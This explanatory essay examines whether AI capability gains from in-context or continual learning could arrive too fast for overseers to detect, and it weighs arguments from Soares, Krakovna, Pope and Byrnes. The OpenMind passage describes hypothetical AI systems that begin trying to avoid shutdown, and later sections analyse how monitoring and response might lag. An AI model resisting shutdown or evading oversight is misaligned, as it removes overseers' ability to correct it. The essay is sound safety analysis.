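# Sudden capability gains from in-context learning, and whether overseers would detect them

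## Learning in the weights and learning in the context

A language model is a program that reads text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word). It can get better at a task in two ways. Its developers can train it, which changes its weights, the numbers inside it. Or someone can put examples, instructions or feedback into the text it reads, which improves its performance without changing the weights. Researchers call this second way in-context learning. It is an everyday feature of language models and much of what makes them useful. One safety worry is that in-context learning, or an abrupt change during training, could make a system much more capable before the people responsible for it notice. A well-known version of this worry is the "sharp left turn", AI safety researcher Nate Soares's name for a hypothetical rapid and general rise in capability during which the methods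 for keeping a system behaving as intended stop working.

### Weights, checkpoints and context

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and large models have many billions of them. Training is a loop in which software feeds the model a passage, compares the model's prediction with the token that actually follows, and computes a loss, a number that grows with the error. The software then calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure is called gradient descent.

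A model with a single weight W, which predicts an output y as W times an input x, is enough to show the arithmetic. For N examples, take the loss to be half the average squared error. One step of gradient descent then changes the weight by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (W·xᵢ − yᵢ)·xᵢ

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Suppose the only example is x = 2, y = 6, the weight starts at 0 and η is 0.1. The first step moves W to 1.2, so the prediction for x = 2 rises from 0 to 2.4. The second step moves W to 1.92, and further steps bring it close to 3, the right answer. A real model differs in scale and in the complexity of its predictions, but the loop is the same.

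Developers periodically save a copy of all the weights during a training run, called a checkpoint. They can load it later, test it as often as they like and compare it with earlier checkpoints. A released model is normally a checkpoint from the end of training. Its weights usually stay fixed from then on because answering a question involves no gradient step, many users share the same weights, and changing them would give the developer a new model to test.

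A model's behaviour can vary even when its weights stay the same, because its output also depends on the context. The context is the text (or other input) a model can read while producing its next output. It may include the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages, documents, web search results and whatever the model itself has written so far. Most systems also draw each token at random from the probabilities the model computes. So a model that answers differently from one day to the next may have the same weights, and need not have learned anything.

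### What the model learns from examples

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gave the first prominent description of in-context learning. It presented GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, and distinguished two loops. The outer loop is training, in which the model acquires a broad set of skills. The inner loop runs while the model reads a single sequence of text and uses those skills to adapt to the task or recognise it, without any gradient updates. Brown, Mann and colleagues tested GPT-3 with an instruction alone ("zero-shot"), with one demonstration ("one-shot") and with as many demonstrations as would fit, typically 10 to 100 ("few-shot"). The usual alternative at the time was fine-tuning, a further round of training that adjusts the weights on thousands of examples of the task. Few-shot scores rose faster with model size than zero-shot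 scores did.

A model can learn an invented rule from its context. If the context contains three demonstrations, "horse → dax", "hammer → wug" and "sparrow → dax", followed by "chisel →", a capable model will continue with "wug". It has learned from the demonstrations that animals go with "dax" and tools with "wug", which it could not have learned in training because the pairing is invented. Once the context is cleared, the model no longer has the pairing.

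*The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt that pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then follows "goodbye" with a blank. The prompt doesn't contain the French for "goodbye", so a model that fills the blank correctly learned its French in training. This is task recognition, because the demonstrations only identify the task as translation. Task learning is picking up a mapping that training did not supply, as in the chisel example.

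Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) measured the two separately in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. They tested models from three families, GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT, on 16 classification datasets, with tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. In one condition they assigned the labels in the demonstrations at random, so the examples still showed the kind of task but not the right answers. In another they removed the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, so the models could learn the task only from how inputs and labels were paired. With random labels the models still did clearly better than chance. The smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, scored about 10 points above chance after eight examples, and neither larger models nor more examples raised scores much. With arbitrary labels, small models gained little from extra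 examples while large ones gained a lot. After 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models matched their own scores with ordinary, correct labels. Scores rose less steeply on harder tasks, where the model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

These models are now obsolete, so the thresholds should not be applied to current systems. The distinction between recognising a task and learning one has held up better, though the boundary is unclear. A model that labels the chisel correctly can already sort animals from tools, and has surely seen many exercises in which made-up words stand for categories, so it may be recognising a familiar exercise rather than learning a rule. Pan and colleagues concede that what they measured could be an advanced form of recognition. Brown and colleagues had earlier described a spectrum, with translation near the recognition end and the use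 of invented words near the learning end. In one of their examples, GPT-3 was told that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, and wrote a sentence in which two people "screeghed" at each other. Lampinen and colleagues argue that a model has learned something in a meaningful sense if it meets a new definition and then uses it to answer questions correctly. For oversight, the label matters less than the fact that the right context lets a model do something it otherwise could not, and that the information responsible may have arrived after testing ended.

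### Two accounts of the mechanism

How far in-context learning can go depends on what the model does with the examples. One account treats it as implicit Bayesian inference, in which the model weighs hypotheses by how well they fit the evidence. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) starts from the observation that the text within a document is coherent. A model predicts the next word of a short biography better if it infers that the text is a biography, so training rewards inferring the hidden "concept" behind a text. A prompt that pairs Einstein with "German" and Gandhi with "Indian" triggers the same inference, and after "Marie Curie was" the model puts most weight on "Polish". The probability of an output given a prompt is the sum, over all concepts, of p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt), and more examples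 concentrate the second factor on the concept that fits.

On this account, learning can be fast. If a model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the right task, and each demonstration is four times as probable under that task as under its only rival, the right task has a probability of about 6 per cent after three demonstrations, 50 per cent after five and 94 per cent after seven. The evidence accumulates steadily, but the behaviour changes within a few examples. The account also limits what a model can learn in context, because the model can only select from concepts it acquired in training. Xie and colleagues assume this in their proof, and they tested it by training small models on synthetic text generated from five concepts. Accuracy improved with more examples when the prompts came from those five concepts, but in-context learning failed when the prompts came from concepts absent from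 the training data. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion by a different proof, which shows that training on a mixture of tasks guarantees in-context learning under mild assumptions, and that the model learns by identifying a task it already has. The range of what a model can learn in context may still be wide, because a model trained on much of the internet has acquired an enormous number of concepts, and Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might reach some unseen concepts by recombining parts of familiar ones.

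The rival account is that training has produced a learning algorithm, which the model runs during the forward pass, the computation that turns the context into the next prediction. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) made this precise for attention, the operation that moves information between tokens. In the earlier model with one weight, if W starts at 0, the prediction for a new input x after one step of gradient descent is (η/N) Σ yᵢ·xᵢ·x. This is a sum of the example outputs, each weighted by how well its input matches the new one, and a simplified ("linear") attention layer can compute it exactly. With the earlier example and a new input of 3, the sum is 3.6, the same as multiplying 3 by the updated weight of 1.2. The stored weights haven't changed, and the improved predictor exists only in the model's activations, the temporary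 numbers it computes as it reads. Von Oswald and colleagues then trained one-layer models on regression problems and found that they behaved almost identically to a step of gradient descent. Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent.

In these experiments every training problem used a freshly drawn rule, so the model had no stock of answers to look up. Its performance is limited by how much data the context holds, how many steps of computation the layers allow, and which family of rules the algorithm can fit, rather than by a list of known tasks. A model that has learned to fit straight lines can fit a line it has never seen, but not necessarily other kinds of rules.

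Researchers disagree about which algorithm the models run. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) found that trained models resemble gradient descent or other standard regression methods, depending on their depth and the noise in the data. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues instead for a faster method that also uses the curvature of the loss. A post on the AI Alignment Forum, *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, raises the more basic objection that von Oswald's group studied small models on toy regression problems, not large language models. That seems right, and von Oswald and colleagues expected their result to explain only part of a complex process.

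The accounts are also compatible. The regression models in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* approached the Bayesian answer as they grew wider and deeper, so a model may carry out Bayesian inference by running a learning algorithm. The accounts differ when a task is new. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) considers a learner trained on a fixed set of regression tasks. Such a learner does best on the training objective by treating every new context as one of those tasks, which prevents it from learning any others. Yet as the training data grew, the learners in that study first approximated a solution that also works on unseen tasks, and only later memorised the training set. They were kernel methods, a classical statistical technique, so the result shows what is possible but doesn't measure any chatbot.

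Theory therefore leaves open how large the gain could be. Tests from early 2026 suggested that models still had considerable room to improve. GPT-5.1, the best model tested on *CL-bench* (2026), solved 23.7 per cent of its tasks, which require knowledge that the model must take from the context. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that open-weight models could form an internal representation of a new meaning and still fail to act on it. Newer models have appeared since, so neither result should be read as a fixed limit.

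### Where a gain can arise

A gain in capability can enter a system at four points, and each leaves a different trace.

During a training run the weights change, and whatever the model gains is present in every later copy. The checkpoints give developers a record to search for the moment of change. (Part of what a run can produce is the ability to learn in context itself.)

A capability gain from in-context learning lasts as long as the context does. It is not stored in the weights, and tests of the released checkpoint can cover only the contexts testers thought to try.

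A gain from in-context learning can carry over to later contexts if the system writes down what worked and software loads those notes again. *From Context to Skills* (2026) describes a simple version, in which the system builds up a short text file of skills and places it ahead of the user's material, without updating the weights. Such a file can grow, anyone can copy it to other instances of the model, and a person can read it because it is in ordinary language. But a model with a long file of notes is not quite the same system that passed its tests, even though the weights are identical.

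The weights may also change after release: a developer may issue a revision, a customer may fine-tune a copy, or a system may train itself as it works. Lampinen and colleagues observe that test-time training, in which a model takes gradient steps on the problem it is working on, already blurs the line between context and weights. They think the line exists partly because of how engineers now build these systems, but note that present models generalise differently from the two kinds of learning. Continual learning is learning that happens after release and persists, through stored notes or new weights.

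### What a test measures

An AI system's overseers are the people and automated systems that test it, monitor it and can restrict or stop it. Before release they rely on evaluations, which are structured tests of what the system can do. The results depend on how the model is tested as well as on its weights. Testers have to choose prompts and tools, and sometimes do extra training, to bring out what a model can do, which is called elicitation. They also need a harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and context management. A model that can run its own code and read the error messages will solve programming problems that a model with the same weights can't solve without those tools.

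GPT-3's results on TriviaQA, a quiz of factual questions, show why elicitation matters. Brown and colleagues reported 64.3 per cent correct with an instruction alone, 68.0 with one demonstration and 71.2 with several. The demonstrations did not contain the answers to the test questions, so the extra facts must already have been in the weights. Capability, in the sense that matters for safety, is what a system can do when it is well prompted, well equipped and trying, and an evaluation that elicits poorly will understate it. A later jump in the score may then reflect better testing, while a real gain from a long context or a file of notes may go unrecorded because nobody has rerun the test.

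The risk from unnoticed gains therefore depends on whether a system can gain a lot of capability in any of these ways, whether it can do so quickly compared with the time between checks, and whether its overseers would see the gain in time to act on it.

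## The argument that learning outside training could outrun oversight

The best-known argument that a system could gain capability faster than its overseers can follow is Nate Soares's account of the sharp left turn. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicts that some team will eventually build a system that generalises far enough beyond its training to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, and so to threaten the whole world more or less by itself. He doesn't expect the system to need training in its most impressive feats, and points out that humans reached the moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering.

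He illustrates the idea with an imaginary developer called OpenMind. The team trains its systems in video games and simulations and finds them easy to direct. The systems learn to let certain characters remove them from a game, they stop strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft, and they answer moral dilemmas as well as other questions. The team concludes that alignment, the work of making a system pursue what its developers intend, was easy. Then the systems' abilities improve quickly outside their training environments, and they begin trying to avoid shutdown.

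This argument combines a claim about capability with a claim about alignment. Soares thinks capability will leap because many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, which pulls a system towards general competence. He thinks nothing comparable pulls its goals towards those of its developers. Either claim could be true without the other. A system could become far more capable in a month and still behave as intended, or it could turn against its developers without becoming more capable. Whether overseers would notice a gain depends only on the capability claim, which matters even if Soares is wrong about alignment, because an obedient system that can suddenly design pathogens is dangerous if a malicious person is using it.

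Soares doesn't explain how the gain would happen in terms of weights or contexts, or settle whether it would come during training or afterwards. It needn't involve recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself, because humans overtook the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains. He admits that people who doubt his view now will probably go on doubting it until it is too late, because he thinks most of the advance evidence is already available. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could systems that passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, though he doesn't specify the thresholds.

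### Four premises

*Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (Krakovna, Varma and colleagues, 2022) divides the argument into three claims. Claim 1 is that capabilities will generalise to many domains, including some for which the system had no specific training. Two optional additions to it are that abilities in different domains will generalise at the same time (1a), and that they will do so in an abrupt phase transition rather than gradually (1b). Claim 2 is that alignment techniques that used to work will fail during the transition. Claim 3 is that humans can't intervene to prevent the transition or to align the system. They may fail to notice the transition because it is too fast or because they aren't paying attention, or they may notice it but be unable to make progress on alignment in time.

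Without claim 2, and with the learning process behind claim 1 spelled out, the argument about capability has four premises:

1. A system can learn by a process other than gradient descent.
2. That process can be faster than gradient descent, and more general.
3. The resulting gain can arrive abruptly.
4. Overseers do not notice the gain, or they notice it and cannot respond in time.

Overseers have less to do in this version than in the original. Krakovna and colleagues were considering people who must work out how to align a system that has already changed, which could take years. Here, overseers need only restrict the system or switch it off, which might take hours, so they have a better chance of acting in time.

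The argument can also work without a sudden gain, because overseers who rarely check can miss a gradual one. In a later review of the post, one of its authors described the sharp left turn as a special case of a more widely shared view that capabilities will generalise far and humans will fail to intervene. That broader view does not require the change to be sudden or to happen in all domains at once.

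### Ways to learn without further training

Krakovna and colleagues list several ways a system might learn outside the optimisation process, only some of which are in-context learning. They compare such learning with human culture, which changes outside genetic evolution and much faster.

The simplest case is a system that writes notes to itself. Suppose an agent (a language model running in a loop with tools to carry out long tasks) spends an hour finding out why a program crashes. It writes the cause to a file and reads the file when a similar crash occurs a week later. This is in-context learning and, because the file outlasts the conversation, also continual learning. In a variant, the system may use a lot of computation to try many prompts, but it keeps only the text of the ones that work best.

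Access to memory works in the same way. In one scenario, developers give a model a memory, its knowledge grows, and its abilities rise sharply past some critical point. In another, developers try to withhold memory but fail because the model's outputs return to it as inputs. For example, a model that posts an answer on a public website and later retrieves the page is using the website as a memory, even though nobody designed it to be one.

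A general meta-learning algorithm, one that learns how to learn, would instead arise during training. The model would first acquire a collection of narrow heuristics, one for each kind of problem, and gradient descent would later replace them with a single procedure that can learn any of those kinds quickly. Comparing checkpoints could in principle locate this change. The procedure would then do its learning in context. Testers who gave the new checkpoint only short prompts might see little difference, because the procedure would help mainly in contexts with a lot to learn from.

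An input that unlocks a faster way of thinking is harder to classify. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a model that reads an explanation of how to reason step by step in some field, and can then do a week's worth of thinking with the computation it used to need for a day's worth. This is in-context learning by definition. But if the model could already reason this way and only needed prompting, the case is closer to task recognition, as in the French translation example, and a tester who tried the right prompt could have found the ability before release.

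Krakovna and colleagues also take some mechanisms from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. A model might search among options internally, reason about how to think better, or use subagents, or its internal processes might undergo a kind of natural selection. These mechanisms could make a system more effective while it works, but they count as learning only if the system retains the results.

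The first premise is already true in a modest sense, because ordinary in-context learning satisfies it. How much a system learns this way is still unclear, but a simple experiment would help to show it. Testers could delete the notes of an agent that has improved with use. If its performance falls back, the gain depended on the notes. If a fresh copy does as well as the improved agent when given a generic instruction that contains nothing the agent discovered, the agent mostly had the ability already, and the premise supports less than it seemed to.

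### The evolution analogy

A much stronger claim is that such learning could be faster and more general than training. Its main support has been an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection changed our ancestors slowly, through small differences in who reproduced, but it produced a brain that learns within a lifetime. People used their brains to build machines that outdo every animal. Soares lists airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity as measures that began rising much faster for life on Earth once humans arrived. In the analogy, gradient descent corresponds to natural selection, and learning from contexts or notes corresponds to human learning and culture.

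Soares calls this the one real example of intelligence being developed that we can look at. One case is weak evidence for a forecast. A commenter on Soares's post asked whether raising a child should count as another.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, raised a more specific objection in 2023. In most species, almost everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only genetic changes pass to the next generation. Pope estimates that a brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Once humans could teach each other, some of this learning survived. Even if only one part in 10,000 did, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. On Pope's account, then, the human jump didn't require a sudden improvement in brains. Brains had been improving gradually, and culture allowed their learning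 to accumulate across generations.

AI developers don't face this bottleneck. To recreate it, Pope argues, they would have to give an inner learning process billions of times more computation than the outer process that shapes it, then delete the inner learner after each outer step. In practice, they spend most of their computation training one large model, and they keep it. Researchers have tried two-level methods, but in one case Pope cites, a group spent 10 to 40 times more computation on the inner loop than on the outer one, and a later group got about the same performance with almost no inner computation. Language models also learn from human writing, so they start with much of the knowledge that human culture has accumulated.

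Pope's objection seriously weakens the analogy as a forecast, but deployed models do have a milder version of the same bottleneck. A popular model works on an enormous number of problems between releases, and by default it loses whatever it figured out in a conversation when the conversation ends. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form lasting new memories. The parallel with animals is loose, since a model starts every conversation with everything it learned in training, and developers can train later models on transcripts. How much useful learning is lost is an empirical question that we can't settle by looking at the history of our species.

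Pope thinks rapid progress could still come from AI systems that contribute to AI research, or from systems that seek out new training data to give themselves useful abilities. He expects either to be less abrupt than the human case and easier to manage, because developers can experiment with both on existing systems.

### Generation, selection and accumulation

In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Steven Byrnes (2025) agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor guide to how developers will build AI. He prefers to compare the genome to the code for a learning algorithm, and a human lifetime to a training run. But he thinks the case for a sharp left turn doesn't need the evolution analogy, because it rests on how knowledge grows.

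Byrnes names three ingredients. Generation is the production and transmission of ideas. Selection keeps the ideas that are true or useful and discards the rest. Open-ended accumulation builds new ideas on the ones already kept, with no fixed stopping point. Science has all three, as does natural selection, with genetic variations in place of ideas. Byrnes objects that Pope explains the human jump through generation alone. Language models already absorb and transmit ideas on a large scale, so on Pope's account no comparable jump remains. If selection and accumulation are the missing parts, the jump may still be ahead.

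One of Byrnes's examples is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, though nobody gave them any new data. DeepMind's AlphaZero also learned chess without human examples, by playing against itself, because the rules of the game determined who had won. In mathematics, a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a formal proof, can provide similar feedback. No such checker exists for law, military strategy or running a business. People manage in those fields partly through what Byrnes calls discernment, the ability to judge whether an idea makes sense and fits with what they already know.

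Pope had proposed that this kind of autonomous learning requires a system to be better at telling its good outputs from its bad ones than at producing good ones. It can then produce many outputs, score them and train on the best. Byrnes accepts this as a partial explanation, but adds that the ability to judge outputs can also improve with practice, even without an outside check. The limit on what a system could teach itself would then rise as it learned.

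*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang et al., 2026) offers some evidence that accumulation depends on selection. Wang and colleagues tested automated methods for improving agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents. Gains compounded only when the improvement loop included regression control, meaning safeguards against losing what had worked before. These safeguards steered the process away from shortcuts that failed to generalise. This fits Byrnes's account, and it also suggests that accumulation may need mechanisms that engineers build on purpose, in which case it would not take them entirely by surprise.

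In 2025 Byrnes judged that publicly available models lacked the full combination. A chatbot could tell a user that an idea was implausible, but it couldn't then correct its own permanent knowledge, as a person does when they drop a mistaken belief. Agents that keep files of notes can partly do this. *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* (2026) counts such files as an early form of continual learning, but describes current models as very weak continual learners.

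The in-context version of the argument depends on whether notes could ever be enough, and Byrnes thinks they could not. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), he argues that a model with fixed weights cannot reproduce what a real learning algorithm does over millions of updates, though he accepts von Oswald's result that in-context learning can imitate a small number of them. In the discussion below the post, he imagines developers training a model from scratch on text with everything related to linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context and asking hard questions that the books don't answer directly.

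Byrnes predicts that the model would fail. A sentence about eigenvectors means nothing to a reader who has never heard of a matrix, so the model would have to build the whole chain of concepts within one forward pass, where the number of layers limits how many steps it can do in sequence. He thinks writing out intermediate explanations wouldn't help, because on the next pass the model would have to interpret that unfamiliar text with the same weights. By contrast, a student who worked through the same books for a few weeks would be changing her brain as she studied.

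A commenter disagreed, arguing that when a model writes a token and then reads it, information from its late layers returns to its early ones, so the model could write explanations suited to its own early layers. Reinforcement learning, which rewards success at a task, could teach it to write better ones. The commenter also doubted that automating AI research would require learning as deep as rediscovering linear algebra, since models already know the relevant fields. *Prosaic Continual Learning* makes a more practical case for notes. Kimi K2.5 still treats the notes at the start of its context as important when they are irrelevant, but newer models use memory better, and the post predicts that this sort of learning will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027.

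Byrnes says nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. If a model succeeded at it, that would strongly support the premise that learning outside training can be fast and general, because the model would have learned an entire body of concepts from its context. The premise would also gain support if an agent's notes from one field improved its work in unrelated fields, or if a gain kept growing with use. It would look weaker if gains levelled off after the first few pages of notes, or if they appeared only in fields with an automatic checker, such as programming and formal mathematics.

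If Byrnes is right, the first premise needs rewording, because he expects the learner he worries about to change its weights as it works, quite possibly by gradient descent. For oversight, the timing of this learning would matter more than the algorithm, since it would happen after the developer's tests. Overseers could at least check whether the weights in use still matched the weights that passed the tests, but a mismatch wouldn't tell them what the system had learned.

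### Capability overhang

Krakovna and colleagues use the idea of a capability overhang to explain how a gain could be abrupt. A system improves steadily at many skills, but the lack of one skill limits its performance in many domains. When it acquires that skill, or receives an input that compensates for not having it, its other skills take effect at once.

Suppose a task has ten steps, each of which needs a different skill, and any failure ruins the result. If a system is 95 per cent reliable at nine of the skills and 5 per cent reliable at the tenth, it completes the task about 3 per cent of the time, assuming failures are independent. If the weak skill rises to 95 per cent, the success rate rises to about 60 per cent. If many tasks depend on that skill, they would all improve together. The gain would be real, but overseers who had measured the ten skills separately could have predicted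 it. They could also have seen it early by doing the weak step for the system.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest several things that could release an overhang. A system might acquire situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and how its training and deployment work, and use it in planning. It could gain this understanding from training or from a document in its context. A few examples in a prompt might also bring out abilities the system already had from training, as they did on a small scale when GPT-3 took the TriviaQA quiz. Or a system might find a better way to use low-quality data, which counts as in-context learning only if the data is in the context.

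*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a possible current overhang. Models have vast knowledge in their weights and can hold hundreds of pages in their contexts, but they have no way to transfer what they learn in context into the weights. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said there was some evidence that continual learning is not as difficult as it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. A developer that adds such a pathway to a product will know it has done so, though it could be surprised by how much the pathway helps. An overhang that the right prompt could release is worse for overseers, because a user might stumble on the prompt.

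In the discussion of his 2025 post, Byrnes defines the sharp left turn as the transition from systems without open-ended autonomous learning to systems with it. He guesses that this transition will be more gradual than a single training run, taking perhaps a couple of years. A commenter argued that progress would be slow anyway, citing the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the computation needed for training rises with the 20th power of the desired accuracy, so that doubling the accuracy takes about a million times the computation. Byrnes replied that humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons over 100,000 years with much the same brains, so learning can add capability without a larger brain. This is a good answer to an argument from scale, but it doesn't show that the gains would be fast. The human gains took 100,000 years, and we can't infer from them how much faster a machine would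 be.

The case for abruptness would be stronger if one addition, such as a memory or an explanatory text, improved performance on many unrelated tasks at once, and by more than testers expected from measuring the skills separately. If those measurements reliably forecast performance on whole tasks, overseers would have less to fear even from a steep rise in the headline score, because a score can jump while measures of the underlying skills rise smoothly. Soares said his view might shift if AI passed capability thresholds without a sharp left turn. That would also count against the premise, but only if someone named the thresholds beforehand.

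### Noticing and responding in time

Whether capability gains outrun oversight depends partly on how often overseers test the system and how quickly they can act. Suppose a system's capability, on some agreed measure, doubles every d days, while overseers test it every T days and need R days to act on a bad result. In the worst case, capability grows by a factor of 2^((T+R)/d) between the last test that found no problem and the overseers' response. With a test every 90 days and 30 days to act, capability that doubles every 120 days would double once in that time, while capability that doubles every 10 days would grow about 4,000-fold. Both rates are hypothetical, but the same schedule could be adequate for one system and useless for another.

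Continual learning would make pre-release tests less informative. *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* warns that once agents carry the equivalent of months of memories, testers may be unable to recreate realistic conditions. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) notes that many existing evaluation and alignment methods assume a single static model. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data would also offer less protection, because a system could learn the material during use.

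Oversight depends heavily on the form of the memory, since people can read notes but not changes to the weights. If all copies of a model share one memory, what one copy learns is available to all of them. *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* suggests auditing agents frequently during use, which may be too expensive, and using agents that store what they learn only as text, though these may lose out to more capable competitors.

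Pope and Byrnes also disagree about what overseers could watch. Pope describes a system that gets ahead by gathering new data in fast cycles, and overseers could count that system's experiments and training runs. Byrnes calls it nonsense to measure progress this way. He thinks the quality of the thinking that decides which evidence to collect and how to interpret it matters most. In his own field, neuroscience, the data needed to answer a question is often already in published papers that nobody has analysed well. A system could then learn a lot without new experiments, and the evidence of its progress would be in its reasoning and notes.

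Byrnes grants that supervision could make a considerable difference. He imagines a designer who creates the first humans, leaves them alone for 100,000 years, and is astonished when she returns. AI developers can check on a system far more often, and can look at its reasoning while it works.

The most direct way to test whether overseers would notice a sudden gain is to cause one without telling them. Testers could give an agent a file of notes that makes it much better at some task, then time how long the monitoring team takes to spot the change and restrict the agent. Quick detection across many such trials would weaken the premise that overseers would fail to notice. Repeated misses would support it, as would long delays in noticing real incidents or the discovery that a released system had spent weeks using an ability that its tests had not revealed. The trials should time detection and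 response separately, because a team that sees the change within an hour may still lack the authority to switch the system off.

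## What counts as a sudden gain

A workable definition is that a gain is sudden if it is large compared with the change an observer expected between two successive measurements. To apply this definition, the observer has to specify the axis along which the system changes (such as model size, training steps, context length or calendar time), the metric for scoring outputs, and the interval between measurements.

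In the earlier example of a model working out its task from demonstrations, most of the change came between the third demonstration and the seventh. A tester who tries no demonstrations and then ten will see a jump, while one who adds them one at a time will see a steep climb with several points along the way. Both testers are measuring how performance changes with the number of demonstrations, so neither result shows how much better the next model will be or how much a system will improve in a month.

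The word "expected" matters too. If a score rises from 20 to 50 per cent and the overseers had forecast 48 per cent, the gain is steep but hardly sudden. They may still have little time to act, but they had a chance to prepare.

A reported jump can arise in three ways. The metric may contain a threshold, so the score jumps while the underlying skill improves steadily. The computation inside the model may change abruptly. Or the change may have been smooth but look like a jump because nobody took measurements in between. These can occur together, and telling them apart often takes extra testing.

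### How steady improvement produces a steep score

Suppose a task has 20 steps, a single mistake ruins the result, and a system gets each step right with probability p. If mistakes are independent, the system completes the task with probability p^20.

| Reliability per step (p) | Average steps correct out of 20 | Tasks completed (p^20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 14.0 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 16.0 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 18.0 | 12% |
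| 0.95 | 19.0 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% |

From the top row to the bottom row, the average number of correct steps rises by about 40 per cent and the completion rate about a thousandfold, although both columns describe the same system doing the same work.

How sudden the gain looks also depends on the spacing of the measurements. Suppose the error per step starts at 20 per cent and halves with every tenfold increase in training computation. A developer who trains a model at each tenfold increase will see completion rates of 1, 12, 36 and 60 per cent. A developer who trains only the smallest and largest models will see a jump from 1 to 60 per cent. The number of test tasks matters too. A system with a reliability of 0.70 per step would fail all 100 tasks in a test more than nine times in ten, and the developer might conclude that it lacked the ability.

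p can also really jump without any change to the weights. Suppose an agent with a reliability of 0.80 per step is working on a 20-step task, and a new harness always reports when a step has failed and lets the agent retry it once, with the same chance of success. Its reliability per step rises to 0.96, and its completion rate rises from 1 to 44 per cent. The average number of correct steps would also jump, from 16 to 19.2, because feedback in the context has made the agent better at every step.

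### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

Most published argument about sudden gains concerns model size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) plotted existing test results for five families of models against training computation. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On the graphs, the score for such an ability stays near chance and then climbs well above it.

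On a set of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion. On Word in Context, a test of understanding word meanings, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example. Brown and colleagues suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, later scored above chance without the architectural change they had suggested, so they had drawn the wrong conclusion from GPT-3's flat scores.

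Wei and colleagues found similar patterns with prompting techniques. Asking a model to write out its reasoning beat ordinary prompting only once models reached roughly 100 billion weights. But they warned that these thresholds were not fixed. A PaLM model with 62 billion weights scored above chance on 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, while two models more than twice its size did not. They suggested better training data as one possible reason.

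All these comparisons are between separately trained models, so none of them shows a single system changing quickly. The word "emergent" doesn't imply speed either. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a physicist's review of how several sciences use the term, takes novelty as the defining feature, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. McKenzie says nobody has established that discontinuity or unpredictability is necessary or sufficient for emergence.

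In 2023 three Stanford researchers questioned whether the jumps were real. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, began with a version of the 20-step calculation in which each step is a token. They assumed that a model's loss per token falls as a power law in its number of weights N. The probability of a correct token and the accuracy on an answer K tokens long are then

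p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α), with α < 0

accuracy ≈ p(N)^K

The accuracy curve bends sharply as N grows, especially for long answers. The expected number of wrong tokens, roughly K(1 − p), falls much more smoothly. Mistakes in real answers are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but treating them as independent reproduced the shape of the published curves.

They tested this on the GPT-3 family, with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy appeared to jump on answers of four or five digits. When they instead counted the edits needed to correct each answer, using the same outputs, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test problems, they also found that even the smallest models scored above chance on strict accuracy. They had only four models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion weights. The 26-fold gap between the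 last two is wide enough to make a smooth curve look like a step.

Many of the other disputed tasks were multiple choice, where a model gets full marks if it gives the right option the highest probability. With two options, raising that probability from 0.49 to 0.51 raises the score from zero to full marks. The Brier score, which here is the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the right option, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24. When Schaeffer and colleagues applied the Brier score to LaMDA tasks on which the multiple-choice score had jumped, the jumps disappeared.

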